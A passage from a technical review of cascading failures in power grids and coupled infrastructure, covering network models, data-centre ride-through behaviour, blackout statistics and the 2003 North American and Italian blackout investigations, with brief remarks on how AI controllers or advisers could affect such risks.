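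Gross and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has been able to control real infrastructure well enough to test the theory on it. They instead used two superconducting networks, stacked with a layer between them that conducts heat but not electricity. Each network alone lost its superconductivity gradually as the temperature rose. When the two were coupled, hot spots in one warmed the other, and both lost their superconductivity abruptly at the same temperature. The mechanism therefore exists in at least one physical system, but the experiment doesn't establish whether a power grid and its control network affect each other as strongly and as quickly.

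### Links that share load

In all these models a link can only pass on harm, but in the sandpile model of Brummitt and colleagues, where grains of sand stand for load, a link can also relieve an overloaded network.

The modeller drops grains one at a time on randomly chosen nodes. A node with too much sand topples and passes one grain to each of its neighbours, which may then topple too. A small share of the grains vanishes on the way so the networks don't fill up. Each node's capacity equals its number of links, so well-connected nodes topple less often but spread more sand when they do.

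The main simulation coupled two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links within its own network and a probability p of having one link to the other network. Brummitt and colleagues counted a cascade as large if it toppled more than half of a network. Raising p from 0.0005 to 0.075, or from about one cross-link to about 150, cut the chance of a large cascade in either network by about 70 per cent. Most cascades are small, so the neighbouring network usually absorbed the sand that crossed over and sent little back.

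Above about 0.075, the risk rose again. More links made it easier for large cascades to enter from the neighbouring network and for diverted sand to return. Each new link also raised the capacity of the nodes at its ends, so the networks held more sand on average, leaving more sand for a large cascade to spread.

The largest cascades across both networks together grew as p rose, even over the range where each network's own risk was falling, so the best level for each network was not the best for the pair. Brummitt and colleagues traced most of this growth to the extra load. When they made cross-links by moving existing internal links, which left total capacity unchanged, the largest joint cascades barely grew. In practice, utilities generally add new lines and keep the old ones, often to carry more power. Two owners could each make a sensible decision about their own grid and still increase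 the risk of a blackout that covers both.

Owners may also disagree about how many links to build. When the nodes of one network had three internal links and those of the other had four, the lower-capacity network faced the least risk of a large cascade at a p of about 0.05, and the higher-capacity one at about 0.3. Small cascades became more common with any amount of coupling. An owner who judged a new link by the number of minor incidents would therefore see it as a mistake even when it made a major incident less likely.

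The sandpile model suits links between systems that carry the same thing. One grid can send surplus load to another, and one data centre can send computing jobs to another, but a grid can't offload electricity onto a telephone network. Brummitt and colleagues also note that their sand does not obey the laws that govern electric current. The sand always goes to a neighbouring node, even though electricity often does not.

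### Why failures in a grid jump

When a power line fails, its load moves to all the remaining paths between the power stations and their customers. Most goes to the paths with the lowest impedance (opposition to alternating current). In a hypothetical network, three routes carry 400, 300 and 200 MW to a city. If the 400 MW route fails, the other two split the full 900 MW three to two, so they carry 540 and 360 MW. If the route now carrying 540 MW has a limit of 500 MW, it will disconnect next and leave all 900 MW to the route that originally carried 200 MW.

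The next failure in a power grid may be far from the first. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) points out that many successive failures in a 1996 blackout in the western United States were hundreds of miles apart. A model in which failures spread only between neighbours would predict such failures in the wrong place.

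Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared damage estimates made with and without power flow. They simulated removing up to ten nodes at a time from 40 areas of the grid in the eastern United States and from a standard 300-node test grid. They used two main measures of damage. The topological measure used only the pattern of connections and recorded how many generators each node could still reach. The other came from a cascade simulation that recalculated the flow of power after every failure and recorded how much demand went unserved.

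Across the 40 areas, the correlation between lost connections and blackout size was only 0.48, so lost connections accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. For random failures, the correlation was 0.21. Many disturbances that removed less than a tenth of the connections to generators still produced very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues concluded that the loss of connections roughly predicts only the minimum size of the resulting blackout.

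The choice of model also changed which nodes looked dangerous. In the power-flow simulations, removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72 per cent of demand on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten random nodes and 5 per cent for the ten that carried the least power. According to an earlier topological study, which drew attention from governments and the press, failures at lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage. That study defined load differently, so the results do not directly contradict it, but a utility that followed its advice might have protected the wrong substations.

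Valdez and colleagues, who work in the physicists' tradition, defend simple models as demonstrations of possible mechanisms, not predictions of how a particular system will behave. They argue that a model with all the details of a real grid has so many parameters that nobody can see why it behaves as it does. This is a fair defence of the claim that coupling *can* cause an abrupt collapse, but it doesn't support using the formula to estimate how close a real grid is to one.

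### One grid with four kinds of link

Korkali and colleagues extended the comparison to coupled systems. They used a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines, and built a communication network by copying the grid's layout and rewiring a tenth of the links at random. Utilities tend to lay control cables along the same routes as power lines, so the two layouts should be similar but not identical. They then joined a fraction q of the power nodes to their counterparts in the communication network, removed 5 per cent of the nodes (about 119) at random, and followed the cascade, repeating this 1,000 times for each setting.

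They tried four versions of the link. The "Coupled Topological" version is Buldyrev and colleagues' model. In the other three, power flows as it would in a grid and the link carries information. Once every simulated minute, a control centre collects measurements from all the nodes it can reach. It then calculates the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines, and sends out instructions to make them.

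| Version | If a node loses power | If a node loses communication | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled Topological | Matching connections in the other network fail | Matching connections in the other network fail | More fragile |
| Ideal | Communication continues on batteries | Does not arise | More robust |
| Intermediate | Communication may fail, with a probability equal to the share of local demand lost | The node carries on without remote control | More robust, but less so than Ideal |
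| Vulnerable | As in Intermediate | The node's generators and customers shut down at once | More fragile |

In the Ideal and Intermediate versions, each increase in q made the grid more likely to keep serving at least half of its demand, up to the point where every node had a link. The control centre could reduce an overload before the overload disconnected a line, and a larger q let it monitor and control more of the grid. Korkali and colleagues also tested four artificial networks, including a lattice and a network with hubs. Coupling helped all four in the fully coupled Intermediate version and harmed all four in the Coupled Topological version.

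In the Vulnerable version, more coupling did harm, though how much depended on the measure. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), an earlier draft by the same authors, also reports the average share of demand still served, and by that measure the harm was slight. Korkali and colleagues regard this version as extreme, because utilities install batteries and local controls to prevent that sequence. They add that in the 2003 Italian blackout, which abstract modellers often cite, communication failures reportedly made the outage longer, which is different from making it spread further.

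The Polish data also show why Buldyrev and colleagues' formula is unsuitable for real grids. The grid has an average of 2.42 links per node, so the formula would require 2.4554/2.42, or slightly over 100 per cent, of the nodes to survive. Two separately wired random networks this sparse could not work together even if nothing had failed. Brummitt and colleagues give averages of 2.40 and 2.91 for two real grids in the southeastern United States. Real grids this sparse work because engineers don't choose the links at random.

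The engineers' simulations have weaknesses too. They use simplified power-flow equations, which according to the 2014 draft are especially inaccurate for very large cascades. The initial failure is also enormous, since losing 119 substations at once would be a national emergency even without a cascade. The results show how coupling affects a grid's response to a disaster, but offer much less evidence about whether a small failure will become one.

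### Starting from a few lines

Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, simulated cascades that began with only three failed lines. They modeled the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 lines, in 46 snapshots representing different seasons, years and levels of demand between 2008 and 2013. After each failure, the model recalculated power flows, estimated how hot each line would get, and removed the next one to overheat. The researchers checked the resulting cascade sizes against outage records from a utility in the northwestern United States.

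Only 10.8 per cent of the links between locations failed from overload in at least one snapshot. Yang and colleagues call the lines with a real chance of failing this way in a given snapshot the vulnerable set. This set made up well under 1 per cent of all lines, averaging 48 out of 7,637 in Texas. Overloads accounted for about a fifth of all failures, and the rest were lines that went dead because others had failed.

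Cascades could spread far from the original three failures but generally stayed within the same region. Large cascades, which cut off at least 300 MW of demand, tended to start when the three failed lines were close to each other and to the vulnerable set. One simulated cascade grew from three failures to 254.

The same three failures could have no effect in one snapshot and cause a large blackout in another. The average cascade size varied by a factor of 10 to 100 between sets of conditions. A companion paper, *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), reports that lines also form groups, some surprisingly large, whose members tend to fail together. A test under average conditions or at a randomly chosen place can therefore miss nearly all of the danger.

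These results only partly support a claim that the worst case is bounded. Most local failures on a grid do not spread, which supports the many operators who say their own site could never cause a blackout. But whether a site is an exception depends on the state of a few dozen lines that belong to someone else, and which lines those are changes over time. Yang and colleagues warn that strengthening the vulnerable lines could make others vulnerable. Thousands of megawatts of new data-centre demand could presumably do the same, and the study's snapshots end in 2013, before most of that demand arrived.

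*Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) builds each of its simulated grids to meet the N-1 rule, so that it survives the loss of any one line, and therefore starts its cascades from pairs of failed lines. It tries every pair, excluding lines whose loss would cut off part of the network, and removes overloaded lines until the overloads stop or the grid splits. If the grid splits, it calculates how fast the frequency would change in each part. That depends on the mismatch between supply and demand and on how much heavy rotating machinery is still running there to slow the change.

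### Data centres as active parts of the grid

None of these grid models simulates customers' own behaviour, so demand stays connected unless the grid cuts it off. *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (2025) notes that ride-through rules have traditionally applied to power stations, while planners treated loads as passive. It also notes that there has been little systematic analysis of what data centres would need to meet such rules. Newer simulations include sites that disconnect from the grid and reconnect according to their own rules.

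Lu, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Dynamic Load Model for Data Centers with Pattern-Consistent Calibration*, wrote such rules into a simulated data centre. With their starting values, a site disconnects from the grid when the voltage has differed from normal by more than 30 per cent for 50 milliseconds. It stays disconnected for at least ten seconds, waits until voltage and frequency have been acceptable for one second, and then gradually restores its demand. The permitted settings vary widely; the minimum disconnection time, for example, can be from one to 60 seconds.

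Lu and colleagues placed several data centres with different settings at random points on a standard test grid with 39 nodes. They applied a short circuit lasting a tenth of a second and simulated the grid for 40 seconds in total. They also ran the model on grids with 140 and 179 nodes.

When one data centre reconnected, its demand lowered the voltage, which could cause another to disconnect. The grid took longer to settle, and the risk rose with the data centres' share of total demand. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of power systems for AI data centres, likewise warns that rapid reconnection causes a step increase in demand that can lower both frequency and voltage.

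Every step in this cascade is a fail-safe action, and none involves an AI error. The cascade also suggests that a local bound should cover a site's reconnection to the grid as well as its disconnection, because reconnection can start another incident at a neighbouring site, even though the first site's owner may see it as the end of the incident.

It is hard to say how likely this is on a real grid. Protective disconnections are too rare to show up in ordinary operating data, so Lu and colleagues could not estimate the settings from measurements. Instead, they drew values at random from ranges based on utility reports. Their records of computing activity came from university clusters and a supercomputer, which may behave differently from a commercial AI site. The simulation shows that plausible settings can produce the effect, but a utility would need its own customers' settings to find out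 whether those settings would produce it.

*Hosting Capacity Assessment of Data Centers with Voltage Ride-Through Capability* (2026) uses simulation to assess how much data-centre demand a grid can accept. For each data-centre size, it rebuilds the grid model and simulates the fault again, because a larger site lowers the local voltage before the fault and changes how that voltage recovers afterwards. Testing a model of the site's equipment against a standard voltage dip would miss these effects. The site passes only if its internal voltage stays high enough and its sudden drop in demand, as seen from the grid, stays below a set fraction of its load.

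In the earlier notation for local bounds, the equipment test calculates H(f, e₀), the harm in fixed surroundings, while the repeated simulation calculates H(f, e(f)), the harm when the surroundings change with f. A site could therefore pass the equipment test but fail the simulation with the same equipment. The simulation takes more work and requires a model of the grid, which the data centre's owner may not have.

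Results also depend on where the modeller puts the data centre. *Evaluating Grid Resilience in the Era of Ever-Increasing Data Centers* (2026) places one on a 30-node test grid, close to the lines and generators that its scenarios weaken, and describes this as a stress test. It compares three levels of constant demand. The lowest uses as much energy as the node did before, which separates the effect of making demand steady from the effect of increasing it. Figures from such a study describe an exposed site, so planners should not treat them as typical.

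### The rule that decides the sign

The most informative comparison in this literature is between Korkali and colleagues' Intermediate and Vulnerable versions. Both use the same grid, communication network and control program, and differ only in what a power node does when it loses communication. That difference determines whether more coupling helps or hurts. No real grid could provide such a clean experiment, because nobody could hold everything else constant.

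Simulations are much better for this kind of comparison than for estimating how often a large blackout will happen. The probability of a blackout depends on the size and location of the initial failure, the protective settings and the day's demand, and modellers have to guess at several of these. A simulation can still get the direction of an effect right when those guesses are quite wrong. Korkali and colleagues found the same direction of effect across five network layouts.

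All of their versions generously assume that the control centre never sends a wrong instruction, though it may lose contact with part of the grid. Coupling can therefore do harm only when it fails. A flawed AI controller could do harm even while the link was working, and with a larger q its errors would reach more nodes.

A program in a distant data centre might run the pumps of several water utilities. If a pump stops whenever it loses contact with the program, the link resembles the Vulnerable version, and every utility that joins is exposed to the same outage. If the pump falls back on a float switch in its own tank, the link is closer to the Intermediate version, and the program may help because it has information from all the utilities. The float switch protects against a wrong command only if it can also override the program.

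## Outage statistics and how far real grid failures spread

Most failures on a real transmission grid do not spread. The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), which runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, logged 6,687 incidents over 14 years in which lines switched off automatically. In 84 per cent of them, no further line went out after the first minute or so. The rest are harder to summarize with one figure, because the few long incidents behave differently from the many short ones.

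### Measuring the ratio from an outage log

Outage logs seldom show which failure caused which, so Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, grouped outages by timing alone. They used 8,864 automatic outages that a North American utility had recorded over ten years. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one, since operators usually finish responding within an hour. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute started a new generation, since protective equipment finishes acting within a minute. This gave 5,227 cascades. Most had only one generation, and the longest had 110.

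They then added up the outages in each generation across all the cascades and divided each total by the one before it.

| Generation | Outages | Ratio to previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,254 | – |
| 2 | 1,143 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 434 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 227 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 155 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 95 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 78 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 53 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 46 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.70 |

The propagation ratio roughly quadruples as a cascade continues, then levels off at about 0.75, though the later figures are noisy. Its average over all generations is 0.29. That average predicts 1.4 outages for each initial one, which matches the log, but it greatly underestimates long cascades. If the ratio had stayed at 0.29, the expected number of tenth-generation outages over the ten years would have been about 0.09, but the log contains 32. At a ratio of 0.75, an outage late in a cascade leads to an average of four,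 counting itself. Even so, Dobson and Carreras calculated that lowering the ratio in an early generation prevents more long cascades than lowering it by the same amount later.

One explanation for the rise is that each outage weakens the grid and makes the next more likely. Another is that the ratio stays constant within each cascade but differs from day to day, so later generations come mostly from stressed days. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 initial outages happen on calm days with a ratio of 0.1, and the other 100 on stressed days with a ratio of 0.8. The next three generations contain 170, 73 and 52 outages. The measured ratio climbs from 0.17 to 0.43 to 0.71, even though neither underlying ratio has changed.

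Storms explain some of the long cascades. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, grouped BPA's outages in the same way and fitted a curve to the number of generations. The fitted chance of ten or more generations is 3.7 per cent for cascades during storms and 0.4 per cent for the rest. A storm is also a common cause, so some of these apparent cascades are lines that the same wind knocked out one after another. But the cascades outside storms follow the same type of curve, in which the chance of a further generation rises as the cascade goes on, so storms can't be the whole explanation. The chance of ten or more generations is also higher between 3 and 8 p.m., when demand peaks, at 1.0 per cent compared with 0.4 per cent at other times.

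### How far away the next outage is

*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) maps the BPA outages onto a network of 361 nodes and 614 lines reconstructed from the log itself. It examines 2,426 steps from one generation to the next. The same line failed again in 23 per cent of the steps, a neighbouring line failed in 17 per cent, and the outages spread further in the other 60 per cent. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles, measured along the lines, and an eighth covered more than 400.

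This agrees with the simulations that calculate power flow, in which failures also jump. But some of the jumps may be coincidences. BPA's incidents began about 18 hours apart on average, so if they were unrelated, another would begin within an hour of any one of them about 5 per cent of the time. Only 16 per cent of incidents appeared to continue, so chance might account for up to a third of those that did, and probably for a larger share of the long jumps than of the short ones. However, Dobson and Carreras doubled their time limits and reported that the ratios hardly changed, which would be surprising if many of the links were accidental.

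### The sizes of blackouts

A line can go out without anyone losing power, so the outage logs don't measure how much harm a cascade did. Researchers measure that harm using the reports that American utilities must file after large blackouts. In *Large Blackouts in North America*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) analysed the reports for 1984 to 2006, merging duplicates and adjusting blackout sizes for growth in demand. They found that large blackouts did not become less frequent over those years, despite the spread of computers in grid control.

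Above about 1,000 MW, blackout sizes fit a power law, in which the chance that a blackout exceeds size x is proportional to x^−α. Hines and colleagues estimated α at 1.2 ± 0.1, so doubling the size makes a blackout about 2.3 times rarer, whether the starting point is 1,000 MW or 20,000 MW. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. In a thin-tailed distribution such as the exponential, every extra 1,000 MW divides the chance by the same factor, and very large blackouts soon become practically impossible.

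Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, used reports from the same period, corrected the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts, and analyzed the two main grids separately as well as together. Their power-law exponent was 1.16 for North America as a whole, 0.98 for the western grid and 0.82 for the eastern, with margins of 0.06 to 0.10. The eastern figure is the least reliable because its data failed the test for a power-law fit.

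The table below shows how the share of lost power that comes from the largest 1 per cent of blackouts varies with the exponent α, assuming that every blackout is at least 1,000 MW. For an uncapped power law with α above 1, that share is 0.01 to the power (α − 1)/α.

| Distribution | Average size | Share of loss from the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 11,000 MW | 66% |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 6,000 MW | 46% |
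| Power law, α = 1.3 | 4,300 MW | 35% |
| Power law, α = 1.2, no blackout above 150,000 MW | 3,800 MW | 18% |
| Exponential | 6,000 MW | 5% |

The cap matters because no blackout can be larger than the grid, and Carreras and colleagues estimate that losing the entire western grid would cut off 150,000 MW. Even with the cap, the largest 1 per cent of blackouts account for several times the share they would in a thin-tailed distribution. The two distributions differ much more in the chance of an extreme event. The blackout of August 2003 cut off about 62,000 MW. Among blackouts above 1,000 MW, about 1 in 140 would be that large under the uncapped power law with α = 1.2, compared with about 1 in 200,000 under the exponential with the same average.

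An average from a few years of such data is a very poor guide to the long-run average. Carreras and colleagues resampled the western records, in which about five blackouts a year exceed 100 MW. The long-run average was about 1,500 MW, but the average for a single year fell within 500 MW of that in only 15 per cent of years. In about two-thirds of years it was below 1,000 MW, so data from a typical year understate the risk. They also estimated that blackouts above 1,000 MW carry more total risk than those between 100 and 1,000 MW. The ratio is nearly 12 to 1 if costs rise faster than blackout size, as they think likely, and about 3 to 1 if costs rise in proportion to size.

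A heavy tail does not by itself show that failures cascade. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, found tail exponents between 0.73 and 1.47 for the cost of outages at five American utilities' local distribution networks. The largest of those events came from extreme weather, which can bring down hundreds of lines without one line's failure overloading another. The exponent also depends on what is measured. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.3 for the number of outages in an event at one utility, but 0.83 for the customer minutes lost. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, so counting outages understates how heavy the tail is for harm to customers.

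### Whether grids drift towards their limits

Several models produce power laws when a grid is loaded close to a critical point, beyond which cascades become much more likely. In *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) argue that economic pressure keeps pushing real grids toward this point. Demand grows and uses up spare capacity until blackouts become more common. Utilities then strengthen the lines involved, blackouts become rarer, and it again makes economic sense to load the grid more heavily.

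The OPA model, named after its developers' institutions (Oak Ridge, PSERC and Alaska), simulates a power grid on two time scales. On the short one, random line failures can set off a cascade of overloads. On the long one, all demand rises by a small fixed percentage between incidents, and any line involved in a blackout gets a slightly higher limit. The model sets no target for line loading, but in a published run the average settled at about 70 per cent of capacity. The resulting distribution of blackout sizes was close to the North American one.

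In one experiment with the model, the researchers blocked overload failures whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded, to represent operators who had become better at handling small problems. Small outages became rarer, as expected, but large outages became more common over the long run as the simulated grid adjusted to the improvement. An AI controller that was good at clearing small overloads could have the same effect if its owner used the improvement to run the lines closer to their limits.

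The evidence that real grids work this way is mixed. If blackouts lead to upgrades that affect later blackouts, the record should show long-term memory. Carreras and colleagues measured this with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a series without memory. For power lost, they found 0.60 in the east, a mild effect, and 0.46 in the west, which does not support the theory. A grid at the critical point should also have a propagation ratio near 1, but the ratio Dobson and Carreras measured from line-outage data levelled off at about 0.75. A defender of the theory could reply that this figure mixes calm days with stressed ones, and that the grid only needs to be near the critical point on stressed days.

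Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, objected that the times between blackouts did not follow the exponential distribution they expected from such a system. This objection is weaker, because Carreras and colleagues showed that these times fit random triggers whose frequency changed slowly over the years. They also argued that the timing of the triggers is separate from how the grid responds to them.

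Other explanations account for the same power law without a drift towards a critical point. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) attributes it to the sizes of cities, which also follow a power law. When a cascade splits the grid and one part loses supply, the largest city in that part largely determines how many customers lose power. In a further theory, highly optimised tolerance, engineers place limited protection where it does the most good, and this pattern creates the power-law tail. Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023) reviewed these theories in *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* and concluded that none yet gives a full account.

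The fits themselves are also open to doubt. A power law describes only the upper part of the data, so Carreras and colleagues' exponent for North America is based on 123 of 512 blackouts. In *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), the power law covered 15 per cent of events when size was measured by energy lost, and under 10 per cent when it was measured by power lost. Hines and colleagues showed that a power law fits their data far better than a Weibull distribution, a common choice in reliability engineering, but with so few large events, other heavy-tailed curves can be hard to distinguish from a power law. Extending the fit beyond the data is riskier still. When Hines and colleagues did this to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century blackout in North America, they got 186,000 MW, three times the size of the 2003 blackout. There is strong evidence that large blackouts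 are much more common than thin-tailed statistics predict, but much weaker evidence that OPA explains why.

### What a clean record proves

Many claims that a system is safe rest on the fact that nothing terrible has happened yet. If large events occur independently at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). The usual 95 per cent upper limit on r is the rate at which this chance is 5 per cent. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is about 3/n a year.

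Twenty years without a large event are therefore still consistent with a rate of 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years. An operator would need 300 years without one to show that the rate is below one a century. If an AI service has run for three years without a large event, its operator can rule out only rates above about one a year.

A long period without a large blackout can easily occur by chance. In the western blackout records, blackouts above 10,000 MW happened about once every 11 years. At that rate, about one 20-year period in six would contain none.

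Operators with many sites can collect experience faster, but only for some kinds of failure. A company that has run 100 data centres for three years without a failure has 300 site-years of experience, which puts the upper limit on the rate of single-site failures at 0.01 per site per year. For events that take many sites offline together, the company has observed one system for three years, so the upper limit is still one a year. These limits apply only to how often large events happen, and if event sizes have a heavy tail, the first one could be far larger than anything the operator has planned for.

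Besides looking at the absence of disasters, engineers can inspect the design, test it, and study small incidents, which are much more common. Dobson calculated that about 1,000 recorded cascades, most of them trivial, are enough to estimate the chance of one with ten or more generations to within a factor of about 1.5. BPA logs that many in about two years. The method assumes that large cascades follow the curve fitted to mostly small ones. That assumption is reasonable within the range of past data but not for a grid that has changed.

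### Records from before large AI loads

The blackout records in these studies end in 2006, and the grid has changed a good deal since then. Carreras and colleagues assumed that the distribution of blackout sizes stayed the same throughout the 22 years they studied. Hines and colleagues, in applying their results to policy, assumed that the risk would stay constant unless the industry changed significantly. Data centres that draw thousands of megawatts in one small area are a significant change.

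Heavier loading would probably increase the share of outages that are large. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (2018) reports an exponent of 1.22 for American outages in the peak summer months and 1.74 in the off-peak winter months. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces an outage's likelihood about three times as much in winter as in summer. If data centres keep lines heavily loaded all year, the summer exponent may become the better guide to outage sizes in every season. OPA's reasoning supports this, since it relies on upgrades keeping pace with demand that grows by about 2 per cent a year. Demand that grows much faster could push a grid past its usual balance until construction catches up. New lines and better controls could offset some of this, so the old records don't establish whether large outages will become a larger or smaller share of the total.

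The old records also leave out the links that large AI loads add. Blackout reports measure the supply customers lost, but not the disturbance customers cause when their own equipment disconnects. A propagation ratio calculated from a utility's log counts only line outages that follow other line outages. If a line fault makes one data centre disconnect, and the resulting rise in voltage makes a second one disconnect, the log shows a single line outage and a cascade that stopped at the first generation.

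## Blackout investigations of faults that spread and faults that stopped

An outage log records that one line failed after another, but seldom records why. After a large blackout, investigators can often work out the reasons from relay recordings, transcripts of control-room telephone calls and interviews with staff who were on shift. Their reports cover few events, but readers can use them to examine, for each event, which limit should have contained the first fault and how the failure spread past it.

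### An alarm system that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

Control-room operators can't watch thousands of readings at once, so they rely on software that raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or a switch changes position. Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up and overflowed the memory set aside for it. The software raised no more alarms, and FirstEnergy had no separate alarm to warn that it had stopped, so to the operators the failure looked the same as an afternoon without problems.

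At 14:41, the server running the alarm software failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. While both servers were down, the operators' screens could take up to 59 seconds to update, instead of the usual one to three.

The failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the first server by 15:08. Its diagnostics indicated that all expected processes were running, so the staff believed they had fixed it. Alarms were not reaching the control room, but the staff did not ask whether they were.

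Most of FirstEnergy's control system still collected correct readings and passed them to the neighbouring utility, AEP, and to MISO, the regional coordinator. AEP called at 14:32 to say a line between the two companies had tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the operators did not believe until 15:42 that the line failures their neighbours reported were real.

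MISO could have provided a second check, but its own software for estimating the state of the grid had stopped working properly. One reason was that a line in another Ohio utility's area had tripped at 14:02 and nobody had entered this in the shared database. The investigators found that losing the line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. The outage mattered only because the missing entry helped prevent MISO from monitoring the grid properly.

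### From three trees to fifty million people

At 15:05 the grid still met the N-1 rule. The investigators' simulations showed that it could withstand any one of more than 800 failures, including the loss of the line that failed next. That line touched an overgrown tree at 15:05:41, while carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. The grid survived, as the rule requires, but it was no longer secure against another loss.

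The N-1 rule gave operators 30 minutes after losing a line to prepare the grid for another failure, so its protection depended on their knowing that a line had failed. A second line hit a tree 26 minutes after the first, and a third was out of service less than ten minutes later. An operator who used the full 30 minutes could have complied with the rule and still been too late for the second failure.

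These three outages were partly a common-cause failure and partly a cascade. FirstEnergy's failure to trim trees made all three lines vulnerable. The loss of the first line also put more current through the second, which grew hotter and sagged further. But the investigators blamed the height of the trees, because all three lines were within their emergency ratings when they failed.

Power that had flowed on the three lines moved to smaller lines, which overheated, sagged and began to fail at 15:39. One of them carried as much as 180 per cent of its normal rating before it failed at 16:05:55. Two seconds later the large Sammis-Star line disconnected, although it had no short circuit.

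The relay on the Sammis-Star line divided voltage by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result usually means that one has occurred. That afternoon, the voltage at one end of the line had fallen to about 91 per cent of normal, and the current had risen to about 120 per cent of the line's rating. This made the result about a quarter lower than it would be at normal voltage and full rated current (0.91 / 1.20 = 0.76). The relay measured the overload correctly and, as its settings required, disconnected a line that the rest of the grid badly needed.

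Less than five minutes later, the Northeast had separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection and was breaking into islands, parts of a grid that run on their own. The separation kept the collapse from spreading to the rest of the interconnection.

The investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped could have averted the wider blackout. That was about 22 per cent of local demand but 2.4 per cent of what the blackout eventually cut off. The cut would have raised the voltage to about 96 per cent and reduced the current to 101 per cent, bringing the relay's ratio of voltage to current back to 0.95. FirstEnergy had no equipment to cut off customers automatically, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

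The failure of the alarm software took away the best opportunity to stop the cascade, though it did not start or spread it. It is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to the software. Operators had an hour between the first tree contact and the loss of Sammis-Star, a long time in a control room. But they had no simulator training or other formal preparation for an emergency, and the trees made it unlikely that they could have restored the lines. Changing the output of power stations would not have been enough. The operators would have had to deliberately black out more than a fifth of the Cleveland-Akron area, and nobody knows whether they would have done so even with every alarm working.

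The alarm failure at FirstEnergy is the closest precedent in these investigations for an AI system that advises operators and fails silently. If such a system normally warns of trouble, people will take its silence as a sign that all is well, and they may then discount a telephone call that contradicts it. A better check than confirming that the program is running would be to feed it a known fault every few minutes and see whether it issues a warning. FirstEnergy's computer staff discovered that a program can be running and still fail to produce alarms.

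The precedent applies only partly to AI. FirstEnergy's software compared readings with fixed thresholds, and when it failed it produced nothing. An AI adviser could instead keep producing plausible but wrong recommendations, which might be harder to notice than a lack of output.

### Italy and the link between power and communications

Six weeks later, on 28 September 2003, Italy had a nationwide blackout. The first fault occurred when a tree fell on a line in Switzerland. *After the Italian nation-wide black-out on 28 September 2003*, a statement from UCTE, the association of continental grid operators, describes this fault as "a normal operational problem". Some 20 minutes later a second Swiss line tripped, and almost at once every line between Italy and the rest of Europe tripped too. Italy had been importing power and could not keep its grid running without it. The countries on the other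 side suddenly had too much power, and their operators cut generation by about 3,500 MW.

The N-1 rule should have contained this fault too, if someone had prepared the grid for another loss in time. The investigators disagreed about who had failed to do this. According to the trade journal Modern Power Systems, UCTE named two primary causes in its final report, the failed attempt to reconnect the first line and the slow reaction of Swiss operators. SFOE, the Swiss energy office, had already disputed UCTE's interim report of October 2003, which gave the same causes. It said that the Swiss coordinator had immediately asked Italy to reduce an excess load of around 300 MW, and that the Italian operator had been too slow. AEEG and CRE, the Italian and French regulators, could not agree with the Swiss on a joint inquiry because the Swiss plan allowed the grid companies to take part.

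On either account, safety depended on two control rooms in different countries agreeing on a correction and carrying it out within about 20 minutes. Each country's investigators put more of the blame on the other country, so their findings about individual operators deserve some caution, but the order in which the lines tripped is much less open to dispute.

The official findings give little support to the view that Italy's 2003 blackout began with two-way dependence between power and communications, although network theorists often cite it as an example of that dependence. Neither of the primary causes UCTE identified was a communication network losing power. The Swiss lines and the border lines also tripped before Italy went dark, so a lack of electricity in Italy cannot explain why they tripped.

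Reports mentioned by Korkali and colleagues suggest that communications failures after Italy's grid separated could still have lengthened the outage. But that would be an escalating failure, whereas the abstract models require a loop that takes down more and more of both networks.

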